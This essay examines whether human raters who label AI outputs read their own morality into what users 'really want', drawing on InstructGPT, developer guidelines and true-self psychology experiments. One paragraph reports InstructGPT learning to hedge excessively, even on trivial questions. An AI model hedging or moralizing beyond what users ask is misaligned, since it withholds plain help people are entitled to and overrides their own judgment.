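# Do human raters read their own morality into what users "really" want?

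## What are raters asked to judge when they label what a user really wants?

Raters are people whom developers pay or recruit to label AI outputs or compare them and mark which is better. Their judgments shape much of the behaviour of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Papers in the field also call them labelers or annotators, and the group includes red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour from a model and often have to judge the intent behind a request. Much of a rater's work is checking quality, such as whether a summary leaves something out or whether code runs. But some of it requires inferring what a user wanted from a few typed lines before deciding which answer serves that user better.

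Experiments on ordinary judgment suggest that people are more likely to see a desire as someone's real value when they approve of it themselves. If raters do the same, an assistant could learn from them to treat users as if they shared the raters' morals. There is little direct evidence about raters, and most of the reason for concern comes from other settings. What developers ask raters to do also matters, because raters can only misjudge what a user wants if their task is to judge it.

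### From a comparison to an assistant's behaviour

After its initial training, a language model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The most common remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An early, well-documented case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its GPT-3 model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for the project and worked in three steps (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

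1. The contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, between four and nine at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. From these comparisons the team trained a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that the contractors would probably prefer.
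3. The assistant answered a further set of prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm adjusted the assistant so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

No human labelled the roughly 31,000 prompts in the last step. The contractors' judgment influenced this step only through the reward model, which had to generalize from the requests they had ranked to new ones.

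When several raters label the same output, developers need a rule for combining their views, such as a majority vote. To save money, the InstructGPT team had only one contractor label most comparisons, so whatever that person assumed about the user went into the data with no other rater's label to offset it.

One of InstructGPT's faults suggests how a rater's habit might pass into a model. The finished model hedged too much, even about what happens to a pumpkin when someone fires a cannonball at it. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to reward epistemic humility. They suspected that the contractors came to favour hedging and that the reward model picked this up, but they did not test this. A moral leaning among raters could pass into a model the same way.

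Developers now give some of this work to language models instead of human raters, but these AI judges still need some view of what the user wanted. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses a version called Constitutional AI, in which the model critiques and revises its own responses against written principles during training, rather than relying solely on human feedback (Fortune, 2026).

### Four things "really wants" can mean

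In a hypothetical case, two users each receive a bonus at work and make the same request for help planning what to do with the money. User A believes she should send it to her parents but feels pulled to spend it on travel, while for User B the belief and the pull are reversed. Both have thought it over, and both mention the belief and the pull. What does each of them really want?

One answer is that raters judge only what the user asked for. Both women asked for a plan, and that request alone gives no reason to prefer either use of the money.

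Raters could also be asked to predict what the user would choose. If A and B usually act on the pull, A will book a flight and B will send the money home.

A third possibility is reflective endorsement, which is a person's approval of one of her own desires after thinking it over. By this standard, A wants to support her parents and B wants to travel, whatever they do on payday.

Finally, "really wants" can come to mean what is good for her. That depends on facts neither woman has mentioned (debts, exhaustion, how badly the parents need the money) and on some view of what makes a life go well.

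The four senses require different evidence. The text of the request settles most of the first. Someone could check the second by waiting to see what she does, and the third by asking her. Her answer would be a first-party label, a judgment from the person whose wants are in question. Even she could be mistaken about the fourth. A rater normally has only the text on the screen and produces a third-party label, which is someone else's judgment about her.

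### What developers tell raters and assistants to infer

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT are four years old and now historical, but they describe the job with unusual openness. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to do their best to infer the intent of the person who wrote the prompt, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. The instructions for the final evaluations defined a helpful answer as one that followed the user's intention, addressed the question she meant to ask even if she had asked it badly, and did not assume context beyond what she had given. Raters therefore had to read the request charitably, but the guidance on helpfulness did not require them to judge what the user would endorse after thinking it over.

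Contractors also considered what was good for the user under a separate criterion, harmlessness, where harm included psychological harm and bad real-world advice. They put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluations. So the same ranking of two answers could reflect a different judgment depending on the stage of the project.

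For borderline cases, the instructions gave raters a guiding question: "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" helping with this task? Raters therefore answer from their own preferences. This works well when rater and user want the same thing, such as a clear answer without padding, but for user B it works only if the rater shares B's view of what the money is for.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors were not the users, and that what a user intended could differ from what a contractor inferred from the prompt alone. Contractors also could not see where an answer would be used. "The user" was itself ambiguous, because many prompts came from customers building products for other people, and a customer might want to maximise the time those people spend on a platform even if they don't want that themselves. At one stage contractors also marked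 whether an output was potentially harmful, but the team dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

The project's figures also don't show whether contractors judged correctly what users wanted, because they only compare contractors with one another or with a model. Contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted those contractors' preferences 72.4% of the time, and other contractors' preferences 69.6% of the time. If most of the contractors had misread user B in the same way, agreement would have gone up.

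Developers now publish long statements of what the assistant itself should infer. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* asks Claude to attend to five things:

- a person's immediate desires, which Claude should read neither too literally nor too liberally (someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several);
- her final goals, meaning the motive behind the request, such as a program that works as a whole;
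- background standards she might never think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language;
- her autonomy, so that Claude may object to the way she wants a bug fixed but should still try to fix it her way;
- her wellbeing, including her long-term flourishing.

The first three stay fairly close to the request and to what the user would choose if she saw the options. Wellbeing adds what is good for her, though Anthropic says that care for the user should not become paternalistic or dishonest. Reflective endorsement applies to the narrower question of reliance on Claude, where acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her skills may not endorse relying on Claude in the same way.

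Anthropic also tells Claude not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. It doesn't want Claude to lecture people who have not asked for ethical guidance, or to condescend to them about their ability to make their own decisions. An assistant that followed this guidance would probably respond to user A or user B by asking a question or laying out both plans, not by explaining what a good daughter does.

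These are aims, and Claude may not always meet them. At a Harvard panel in September 2026, where the moderator read out the constitution's lines on sycophancy and flourishing, Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic's in-house think tank conceded that Claude does not follow the constitution "100 percent of the time", according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Anthropic wrote the constitution primarily for Claude. It wants the rest of Claude's training to be consistent with the document, but this does not tell us what wording human raters see.

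OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, starts from instructions. OpenAI describes a chain of command in which models should follow the Spec together with applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. OpenAI says it chose this approach because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Its goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. A summary of an earlier edition is more direct about users' deeper aims. According to that summary, OpenAI wanted models to work to understand the user's goals, clarify uncertain details and give critical feedback where appropriate, without steering the user with an agenda, to help users make "their own best decisions".

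Both companies ask their assistants to look past the user's literal words, and both warn against taking over the user's decisions. Those warnings work best against biases that raters can notice in themselves. A rater who thinks B is selfish, and prefers an answer that tells B so, can see that a rule against moralizing applies to her. A rater who sincerely believes that B, deep down, wants to look after her parents won't see this, because she will think she is serving B's final goals.

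### Whose judgment a label carries

Whether that second rater has made a mistake depends on what her label is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a rater's judgment can play.

Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' own beliefs or preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. A good rater answers as the designers would, and the designers may overrule any answer they think is wrong. Under *evidence*, raters supply information the designers lack, either about some fact or about what a community believes and prefers, so the designers have a reason to listen even where they disagree. Under *authority*, raters help decide how the system should behave because they represent the wider public, somewhat as a small legislature would. For Coyne, they therefore need to be a random or representative selection of the population, and the developer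 probably has to agree to be bound by their decisions.

Each role suits a different question. A rater asked "Which best fits company policy?" applies the designers' standards. A rater asked "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" uses her own knowledge, and one asked whether the system should be able to produce an output at all helps decide what the rules should be. The roles also need different checks. Comparing labels with the designers' own answers makes sense when raters act as an extension of the designers, but not when they act as an authority, because then their judgment is meant to be independent.

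Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, with good reason. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and chose contractors partly for agreeing with them, with a soft cutoff at 75%. They said they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the contractors'. Coyne classes Anthropic's 2022 RLHF work as evidence. Its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them by agreement. Many instructions fit no single role. Coyne's example is the InstructGPT instruction to make sure outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless, which leaves open whether contractors should go by company policy, their own sense of the words or community standards. He expects such instructions to produce inconsistent labels, and thinks this may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

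A rater who approves of filial duty might label B's real want as "parents". If the label is meant as evidence about B, she has made a measurement error. Under pure extension, the test is whether the designers would have said the same. They might have, in which case her label is accurate even if it describes B badly. Under authority, her moral outlook is part of what the process is meant to collect. Coyne recommends authority for questions such as whether an assistant should take a stance on who won a disputed election. A representative body could likewise settle how an assistant should talk about money and family, but it could not settle by vote what B wants.

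InstructGPT is less clear-cut than its label suggests. Coyne allows that designers may want raters to track some outside standard. In that case, raters should be chosen for their skill at tracking it, and extension has to meet the demands of evidence. The instruction to infer the user's intent looks like a case of this kind. The designers wanted to know what the user meant, so a contractor who substituted her own morality would have failed both the designers and the user. The same would hold if a developer asked raters to go by reflective endorsement. The charge of mismeasurement is much weaker for a question like "is this answer appropriate?", which doesn't mention the user's mind.

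### Three ways a rater's own outlook can enter a label

Suppose the developer asks raters which use of the money each user endorses on reflection. A rater who follows this instruction answers "parents" for A and "travel" for B. Other raters may judge by a different standard.

| What the rater goes by | Label for A | Label for B |
|---|---|---|
| The user's reflective endorsement | Parents | Travel |
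| Approval of filial duty (moral asymmetry) | Parents | Parents |
| The rater's own taste for travel (projection) | Travel | Travel |
| Endorsement, then disapproval of the trip (moral penalty) | Parents | Travel, but with a low mark for an answer that helps her go |
| A forecast that the pull will win | Travel | Parents |
| A belief that generosity is good for people | Parents | Parents |

*Moral asymmetry* means that a judge, given the same evidence about a person's mind, more readily counts a desire as that person's real value when the judge approves of it. The example needs two users so that we can compare judgments made on equal evidence. A and B have told the assistant equally much about themselves, and their situations mirror each other. The rater who is swayed by filial duty gets A right, so her bias shows only in her answer for B.

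*Projection* means assuming that another person shares one's own preferences, moral or not. It does not require moral approval. A rater who loves travel may label both women "travel" even though she thinks sending money home is nobler. But if a rater admires filial duty and would also send the money home herself, she labels both women "parents", and a researcher can't tell from her labels whether approval or projection produced them. To separate the two, the researcher needs raters whose approval and preference differ, such as people who think one ought to support one's parents but would still buy the ticket.

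A rater applies a *moral penalty* when she understands what the user wants but marks the response down because she disapproves of the request. She knows that B endorses her own wish to travel, but she does not want an assistant to help with it. Better information about B's mind would not change the rater's label, because she has not misread B.

The bottom two rows of the table are a reason not to infer bias too quickly. A rater who takes "really wants" to mean what the user will do gives the opposite of the reflective answers, and moral views play no part. One who takes it to mean what is good for the user may answer "parents" twice, the same labels as the rater with the asymmetry. This rater's moral views do shape her labels, but she is answering a different question, and a clearer instruction might be enough to correct her.

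Most preference data are harder to interpret than this because raters choose between answers without saying what they think the user wants. Suppose B's request gets two replies, one that plans a trip and one that suggests transferring the money to her parents. A rater who prefers the transfer may think B really wants it, but she may also prefer it because she would want it herself, disapproves of the trip, or counts a risk to B's savings as harm. The reward model receives the same comparison in every case. InstructGPT's rating form collected slightly more information, with an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and a separate box for answers that failed to follow the correct instruction or task. A contractor who disapproved of the trip but accepted that B wanted it could have left the box unticked and still given the travel plan a low score. If her moral views had instead led her to believe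 that B didn't really want the trip, she would have ticked the box in good faith.

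## Do people treat the desires they approve of as a person's real values?

Users A and B have the same conflict in reverse, since each believes she should spend her bonus the way the other feels pulled to spend hers. Psychologists and philosophers have run experiments with mirrored cases like these since at least 2009. These experiments are the main evidence for moral asymmetry, but the participants were students and online survey-takers rather than AI raters, and the people they judged were fictional.

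### Jim's beliefs and Jim's urges

People can want something without valuing it. A frustrated parent may want to treat her child fairly and also feel an urge to scream at him, but it would be odd to say that she values screaming. Philosophers have usually explained the difference by what a person approves of on reflection. Michael Smith and David Lewis both come close to this idea of reflective endorsement. Smith holds that valuing something requires believing it is good, while Lewis holds that it requires a second-order desire (a desire about one's own desires), such as wanting to want fairness.

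In *The Ordinary Concept of Valuing* (2009), Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder tested whether ordinary people use the concept this way. They wrote two stories about a man called Jim. In one, Jim lives among people who mostly believe in racial equality, and he agrees that he ought to advance everyone's interests equally. But he sometimes feels a pull in the opposite direction, sometimes acts on it in ways that foster discrimination, and wishes he could stop feeling it. In the other, loosely based on *Huckleberry Finn*, Jim lives among extremely racist people and agrees that he ought to favour his own race. He sometimes feels a pull toward equality, sometimes acts on it, and wishes he could stop feeling it.

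Neither Jim endorses his urge, so Smith and Lewis would say that neither urge is one of his values. But participants tended to say that the second Jim did value equality, while the first did not value discrimination.

*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) repeated the experiment with 54 undergraduates, each of whom read one story. One group rated the statement "Despite his conscious beliefs, Jim actually values racial equality", and the other rated the same statement about racial discrimination. Participants then rated whether Jim's feelings, his beliefs and his "true self" (the person he really is deep down) drew him toward that value. The scale ran from 1 ("strongly agree") to 9 ("strongly disagree"), so lower numbers mean more agreement.

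| What participants rated | Urge toward equality | Urge toward discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Jim actually values it | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him toward it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him toward it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him toward it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

The difference in valuing is more than two points, or a little over one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind. But 4.41 is only just on the agreeing side of the midpoint. Participants were fairly sure that Jim did not value discrimination, but only mildly inclined to say that he valued equality. Their answers also varied widely, so many who read about the urge toward equality probably disagreed that he valued it.

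The ratings of feelings and beliefs did not differ significantly between the two groups. Both groups agreed that Jim's feelings pulled him toward the act and disagreed that his beliefs did, as the stories described. An experiment this small could miss a slight difference, but there is no sign that readers thought the racist Jim secretly believed in equality. The two groups accepted the same facts about his mind but gave different answers about what he valued.

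Newman and colleagues asked whether Jim valued what he felt an urge toward, but not whether he also valued what he believed in. People can hold conflicting values, so a participant could think that the racist Jim values both equality and the advantage of his own race. The experiment therefore shows that people count an urge they approve of among a man's values, but not that they stop counting the belief he endorses. Similarly, a rater could think that user B values both supporting her parents and travelling. This would do little harm if the rater could write both down, but a rater who has to choose between a travel plan and a money transfer has to put one of B's values first.

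### A good self deep down

To explain the effect, Newman and colleagues suggested that people assume everyone has a true self drawn toward the good, and that they count a desire as a value to the extent that it seems to come from that self. Other researchers have different explanations, and some doubt that the effect is a mistake.

To test their explanation, the team used mediation analysis, a statistical method for checking whether a difference in one rating could account for a difference in another. The true-self ratings accounted for a significant part of the difference in valuing, while the ratings of feelings and beliefs did not. This fits the explanation, but participants had answered the question about valuing first, so they may have chosen true-self ratings to match that answer.

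The team found similar patterns in judgments that seem to have little to do with morality, such as whether someone is happy. They gave 161 online participants stories about people who feel good nearly every day, rarely feel bad and are highly satisfied with their lives. In one pair of stories, Maria is either a devoted mother or a would-be celebrity who is honest and kind only to friends who know someone famous. Another pair contrasted a nurse who helps patients with one who poisons them. On a scale where 7 meant "strongly agree", participants' average agreement that the person was happy was 6.25 for the good lives and 5.21 for the bad ones. They still thought the bad characters were happy, but less so, even though the evidence about how they felt was the same. They also agreed more that the bad characters felt very differently about their lives deep down (5.35, against 3.93 for the good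 characters). A rater judging a user's satisfaction could make the same inference about someone they disapprove of, even if she has just said she is satisfied.

Another test concerned weakness of will. John, a professional assassin, decides to quit and look for peaceful work, but the next day the money sways him and he kills again. In the mirrored version, he decides to keep killing, but the next day he is overcome by the feeling that it is wrong and looks for other work. He breaks his resolution in both versions. The 139 participants read about either John or a robber in the same position. They mostly agreed that the character showed weakness of will when he did the bad thing (5.73 out of 9), but mostly disagreed when he did the good thing (2.74).

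The true-self ratings in this experiment were less striking. Participants generally disagreed that John had gone against his true self even when he killed or stole (3.42), and disagreed more firmly when he did the right thing (2.67). They were also less willing to say that the good act went against his earlier decision (5.90, versus 6.36 for the bad act), although both versions of the story say plainly that he went against it. Moral views may therefore sometimes affect how people read a stated fact, as well as how they interpret it. But the difference is small, and the ratings of Jim's beliefs showed nothing similar.

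The evidence was weaker for praise and blame. People usually blame someone less for a bad act done in uncontrollable anger than for the same act done calmly, but they don't give less praise for a good act done in uncontrollable sympathy. Among 327 participants, this pattern fell just short of statistical significance. Participants also said whether the person who acted wanted to have the impulse. Their answers did not account for the pattern, but the true-self ratings did.

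None of these four experiments could show that beliefs about the true self cause the other judgments, so in a fifth, Newman and colleagues tried to change those beliefs directly. They told 570 participants that a man named John was either fundamentally good or fundamentally evil "deep down in his very essence", then gave each participant one of the earlier stories with John as the main character. If these beliefs do cause the judgments, participants told that John was evil should think he values discrimination more when he feels an urge toward it, and is happier living a bad life, than participants told he was good.

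Across all the stories, the ratings moved in the predicted direction. The size of the change varied a great deal:

- happiness rose by 0.53 standard deviations when John was evil;
- blame rose by 0.35;
- weakness of will, when he failed to carry out a bad plan, rose by 0.16;
- valuing rose by 0.10.

The happiness result also counts against the simpler explanation that people just don't like to call a bad person happy, because participants called John happier when they thought he was evil to the core. But only about 140 people answered the question about valuing, so a difference of 0.10 could easily be chance. They had taken in the description, because the two groups gave very different ratings of how good or evil John's true self was. So there is good evidence that beliefs about the true self affect judgments of happiness, but much less that they explain judgments of what someone values.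 The asymmetry in valuing could still be real even if this explanation for it is wrong.

### Liberals and conservatives reading about the same man

Nearly everyone who reads about Jim thinks equality is better than discrimination, so we can't tell from his stories whether participants were following their own morality or responding to something about racism that almost any reader would notice. To find out, researchers need a case where readers disagree about what is good.

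For their third study, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) wrote two versions of a story about a man in conflict over homosexuality. In one, he feels strong distaste for people who engage in homosexual behaviour but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable. In the other, he has a strong desire to sleep with men but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is morally wrong. They asked participants whether the man's *belief* was part of his true self.

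Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief was part of the man's true self and that the condemning belief was not, while conservatives tended to say the reverse. These answers don't fit the view that people identify the true self with whatever someone concludes on reflection, which would have led participants to count both beliefs, or with urges and feelings, which would have led them to count neither.

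This is the most important result for raters, because people who read the same text reached opposite conclusions about the same man, and their own politics predicted which one. In the stories about Jim, the researchers changed the text. Here they could keep the text the same and compare the judges, as a developer can when several raters see one user's request. If the raters behaved like these participants, a liberal and a conservative could disagree about what the user really wants while both sincerely believed that they were describing him.

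The study does not fully separate moral asymmetry from projection. A liberal who approves of the accepting belief almost certainly holds it herself, so she may be attributing it to the man because she thinks it is good or because it is hers. Researchers also can't assign people to be liberal or conservative, so the two groups may differ in other ways that affect how they imagine the man, such as how many gay people they know.

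### A larger replication

The early samples were small. Newman, Bloom and Knobe tested 130 people in their first study, which compared morally good and bad behaviour, and 201 in their second, which compared liberals with conservatives on a range of political topics. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. They left out the study of the man conflicted about homosexuality, partly because it involved religion, which they considered a sensitive and fast-changing topic in the United States.

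Lee and Feldman published their work as a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the plan before the researchers collect any data. This makes it harder to choose a method after seeing which one gives the desired result. The editor, Chambers (2025), confirmed in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"* that none of the data existed before approval, and judged the replication a success. One reviewer objected that Lee and Feldman had kept participants who admitted to poor English or to not taking the survey seriously. The pair later ran the analysis without those participants and found that it made no difference.

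Participants read about someone "different from you in almost every way" who used to behave in one way and now behaves in another. This description should make projection less likely but can't rule it out. For changes such as going from mistreating ethnic minorities to treating them with respect, or the reverse, participants chose whether the person's true self or "surface self" had caused the new behaviour. On average, they credited the true self with 2.72 of four good changes and 2.14 of four bad ones. When they instead rated how true the person was now being to the deepest part of himself, the average was 6.81 out of 9 for good changes and 5.23 for bad ones.

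People favoured good behaviour, but they still saw some bad behaviour as genuine. For four of the eight bad changes, more participants chose the true self than the surface self. Participants also rated good and bad changes as reflecting the surface self to almost the same degree. The results varied by story. Participants credited the true self about equally often whether a romantic partner changed for the better or for the worse. For a boss, they credited it more often when he changed for the worse. Ratings on the nine-point scale, however, favoured the good change in both cases.

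The political results were stronger. Lee and Feldman used eight changes in a person, four toward conservative values and four toward liberal values. The conservative changes included an atheist becoming religious and a promiscuous person becoming monogamous. The liberal changes included a sexist starting to treat women as equals and someone who denied global warming starting to support the environment. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far each change came from the person's true self emerging.

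| Participants | Changes toward liberal values | Changes toward conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Independents (160) | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Independents barely distinguished between the two kinds of change, while liberals and conservatives each favoured their own side by more than a point. Most of the disagreement was over the conservative changes, where averages ranged from 7.03 among people who called themselves extremely conservative to 4.34 among those who called themselves extremely liberal. The two sides were much closer on the liberal changes, perhaps because these included a greedy person becoming generous and a vandal leaving abortion clinics alone, which most conservatives would also welcome.

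In their replication, Lee and Feldman found a smaller difference between good and bad changes than Newman, Bloom and Knobe had found in the original studies, but a far larger political effect. The interaction between a participant's politics and the type of change accounted for about 35% of the relevant variation in ratings, compared with about 4% in the original. Lee and Feldman let independents identify themselves as such instead of making everyone choose a side, which may have left more committed people in the liberal and conservative groups. They also used a different rating scale. The original figure still looks too low to use as a guide to how much a judge's politics can matter.

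### Cynics and other countries

FORRT's online atlas of replications has an entry, *Value Judgments and the True Self*, that lists Lee and Feldman's work as the only recorded replication of the 2014 paper. The entry omits *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes* (2018), in which De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues had already reused the design to test whether the effect is limited to optimists or to Americans.

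In their first experiment, 280 Americans read about people who had changed for the better or for the worse. Some participants predicted whether each person would go back to his old behaviour, and others rated how true the new behaviour was to his deepest self. All of them then answered questions about how much they distrusted other people, with statements such as "If you do not watch yourself, people will take advantage of you". The more misanthropic participants were, the more they expected people who had reformed to relapse, but misanthropy made no difference to the ratings of the deepest self. Even the most misanthropic participants rated improvements as truer to the deepest self (5.92 out of 9) than deteriorations (4.10). The team found the same pattern when they asked about weakness of will without mentioning a true self.

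"Really wants" can mean what a user will choose or what she wants deep down. A cynical rater might predict that user A will spend her bonus on a flight and still think that, deep down, A wants to help her parents. Asking raters to predict what users will choose could avoid some of the asymmetry, although the predictions would reflect the raters' cynicism instead.

De Freitas and colleagues then compared participants in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. The researchers chose the last three countries because people there tend to define themselves more by their relationships than Americans do, and participants' descriptions of themselves confirmed this difference. In all four countries, participants were more likely to say that a change came from the true self when it was good than when it was bad or neutral, and the effects were similar in size.

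The participants outside the United States, however, came from public universities, so they may resemble American students more than they resemble their own compatriots. The team also removed many people for failing an attention check, including 68 of the 170 in Singapore. Because the researchers decided which changes counted as good, the comparison shows that people in four countries favour behaviour widely thought to be good. It did not test whether Colombians or Russians who disagree about morality also disagree about the true self, as American liberals and conservatives do.

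### When neither desire seems good or bad

This leaves open what people do when they have no moral view about either desire. *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024) addresses that question with three versions of a story about a woman called Sandra. In the version familiar from philosophy, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Most people feel that the craving is not part of her true self, and philosophers have usually said this is because she rejects it.

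Knobe then reversed the case. Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it, because all her friends use the drug and she wants to fit in. She rejects her aversion just as firmly as she rejected the craving, but people tend to think that the aversion *is* part of her true self. Knobe concluded that people discount the craving because they think it is bad for her to take heroin, not because she rejects it. On his account, rejection seemed to matter only because the desires people reject in themselves are often bad ones.

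In the third version, Sandra is a student choosing between two subjects. She strongly wants to study subject A and stays up at night reading about it, but whenever she thinks it over she decides she ought to study B. Few readers will have a moral preference between the two. According to Knobe, most people see the desire for A as closer to her true self. He gave no figures for this in his post, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments above.

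If he is right, a rater could misjudge what users endorse even if her morals play no part. A rater with no view about family duty might label user B's real want as "parents" simply because B's feelings pull her that way. A rater who thinks B ought to support her parents would give the same label. The two raters would differ on user A, whose real want the first would label "travel" and the second "parents".

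A good experiment also needs a neutral case for comparison, and the experiment with Jim had none. Without one, nobody can tell whether participants promoted the urge toward equality because they approved of it, demoted the urge toward discrimination because they disapproved of it, or did both. Lee and Feldman did include neutral changes, such as switching from one kind of computer to another, but their two measures gave different results. When participants had to choose a cause, they credited the true self with neutral changes less often than with bad ones. On the nine-point scale, neutral changes scored between bad and good ones.

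### Nobody can ask Jim

Readers of Jim's story learn what he believes, what he feels and which of the two he wishes he could change. AI users seldom explain themselves so fully. Someone who asks for help planning how to spend a bonus may not mention any beliefs or feelings, and may not have any inner conflict. With less to go on, raters might rely more on their own sense of what people are like deep down. Or they might take the request at face value, because nothing in it suggests a hidden self. These experiments can't show which is more likely.

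The stories also tend to involve large moral differences, such as racism, murder and poisoning patients. The political changes in the replication are closer to the disagreements that raters and users might have, and the effect there was substantial. But that replication measured beliefs about the true self, whereas the figures for *valuing* come from 54 students. Developers don't generally ask raters about a user's true self either. The effect doesn't depend on that phrase, since it also appears when researchers ask about happiness or weakness of will. Heiphetz (2018) described another example, in which adults thought that a fictional character's identity would change more if he changed for the worse than for the better. Even so, people may be more likely to give a moral answer when asked about someone's deepest essence than when told to infer what a user meant.

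Fictional people also can't correct how others describe them. Knobe discussed the real case of Mark Pierpont, an "ex-gay" Christian torn between his desires and his convictions. As quoted in The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), Knobe argued that people would disagree about which side was the real Pierpont depending on whether they thought a gay life was worth living. The writer Noah Millman replied that Pierpont himself would probably say the real him was "the one in conflict", since the desires and the repression both came from him. Most of these experiments didn't offer that answer, because they asked whether one side or the other belonged to the true self. Millman was guessing too, but someone could have asked Pierpont. Nobody can ask Jim what he values, so when two readers disagree about it, the experiments can't show which of them has misread him.

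## Is that a mistake about the person, or sensible interpretation?

Two readers of Jim's story can agree about everything it says is in his mind and still disagree about what he values. Whether either is mistaken depends on how they reached their answers. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed four main explanations. Some imply that a more precise question would remove much of the asymmetry, while others imply that it would affect raters' answers to almost any question about a user's mind.

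### Four explanations of the asymmetry

Knobe and Roedder, who wrote the original stories, traced the difference to the ordinary concept of valuing. They treated the concept as a cluster of features, none of them necessary or sufficient: believing that something is good, feeling motivated to promote it, feeling guilty about failing to promote it, and wanting to want it. They also included whether the thing really is good, a feature that lies outside the person's mind. On this view, someone who says that Jim values equality hasn't misread him. She is using the word as other people do, and by ordinary standards her statement is true partly because equality is good.

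In *Person as scientist, person as moralist* (2010), Knobe defended a broader version of this idea. He concluded that moral views are part of people's ability to understand minds, rather than something that sometimes interferes with a purely factual ability like a scientist's. His best-known evidence is a story about a company chairman whose vice-president tells him that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and goes ahead. Most people say he harmed it intentionally. When the programme will help the environment instead, most people say he helped it unintentionally. Similar differences appear when researchers ask what the chairman "decided" to do.

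The philosopher Antti Kauppinen accepts that people more readily attribute values they share, but denies that the concept of valuing has a moral component. In *Lovers of the Good* (2006), he argues that "valuing" refers only to psychological states, and that people's own moral views affect an earlier step, working out which states someone has. At that step people follow Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which means they look for a reading on which the other person is consistent, believes mostly true things and is "a lover of the good", where "good" means good in the interpreter's own eyes.

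Kauppinen gives the example of Jonathan, who thinks George W. Bush is doing a great job as president. A critic of Bush will first suppose that Jonathan has some facts wrong. If his facts are right, she will suppose that he has questionable values, and only as a last resort that he is irrational. At each step she attributes beliefs to him that nobody has told her he holds, and she prefers ones that don't make him out to be crazy or evil.

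Kauppinen thinks people do the same with the stories about race. He was responding to an early draft in which the man, then named George, also feels guilty. One George believes he should favour his own race but feels guilty about doing so. His guilt is easy to explain, because he grew up among racists, has begun to feel ordinary sympathy for people of other races, and is starting to change his mind. The other George believes in equality but feels guilty when he helps people of other races. Kauppinen found this guilt almost unintelligible, and expected readers to treat it as a glitch unconnected to the rest of the man's outlook. On this account, the two descriptions have the same form, but readers imagine two different minds, and the commitment to equality is deeper in both. This can't be the whole explanation, because the later stories about Jim don't mention guilt and participants still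 treated the two versions differently.

Newman and colleagues list another rival explanation, from the philosopher Chad Gonnerman. In 2008 he followed up the original experiment with a study of the desires and moral beliefs that people attribute to others, and argued that his results undermined the case for a moral component in the concept of valuing. He suggested that the processes we use to read other people's minds are biased. Such a bias could produce the same labels as charitable interpretation. But Kauppinen thinks interpreters have a good reason to lean toward the good, whereas a bias in mindreading need not reflect anything about the person.

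The last explanation is that people assume everyone has a good true self. Kauppinen's explanation is similar, since he also says that people count the good attitude as someone's real value because they see it as "more deeply anchored in her true self". The main difference is how easily people give up the idea that someone's real values are good. A charitable interpreter gives it up when the evidence is strong enough, and Kauppinen notes that nobody has trouble attributing vile values to Hitler. People who assume that everyone has a good true self may hold on to the idea for longer. Newman and colleagues suspected that some of their participants still saw good in John after reading that he was evil to the core, much as *Star Wars* audiences accept that Darth Vader has some compassion.

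### Instructions to report only what is in the user's mind

Suppose a developer tells raters to report only user B's psychology and ignore whether her desires are good. None of these explanations comes with a test of that instruction on raters, but each suggests how they would respond.

| Explanation | Would the asymmetry survive the instruction? |
|---|---|
| Moral component in the concept | Mostly not, if the question asks what B believes, feels and endorses instead of what she "values" |
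| Charity | Yes, wherever B's message leaves a gap for the rater to fill, but less as B says more about herself |
| Biased mindreading | Yes, even in questions about ordinary desires and beliefs |
| Good true self | Yes, if the question invites the rater to consider what B is like "deep down"; less for feelings B has described |

The existing experiments only partly separate these possibilities. Participants rated Jim's beliefs and feelings similarly in both stories, which counts against a bias so broad that it distorts everything people think about someone's mind. It doesn't count against charity, because charitable readers interpret what a story leaves out, and the stories had already described those beliefs and feelings. Kauppinen proposed asking about the missing parts, for instance whether George probably has doubts about his moral beliefs, or would want to make friends with people of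 any race who share his interests. If he is right, people who agree with such statements should be more likely to say that George values equality. He thought interviews would work better than fixed questions, because readers may fill the gaps in different ways.

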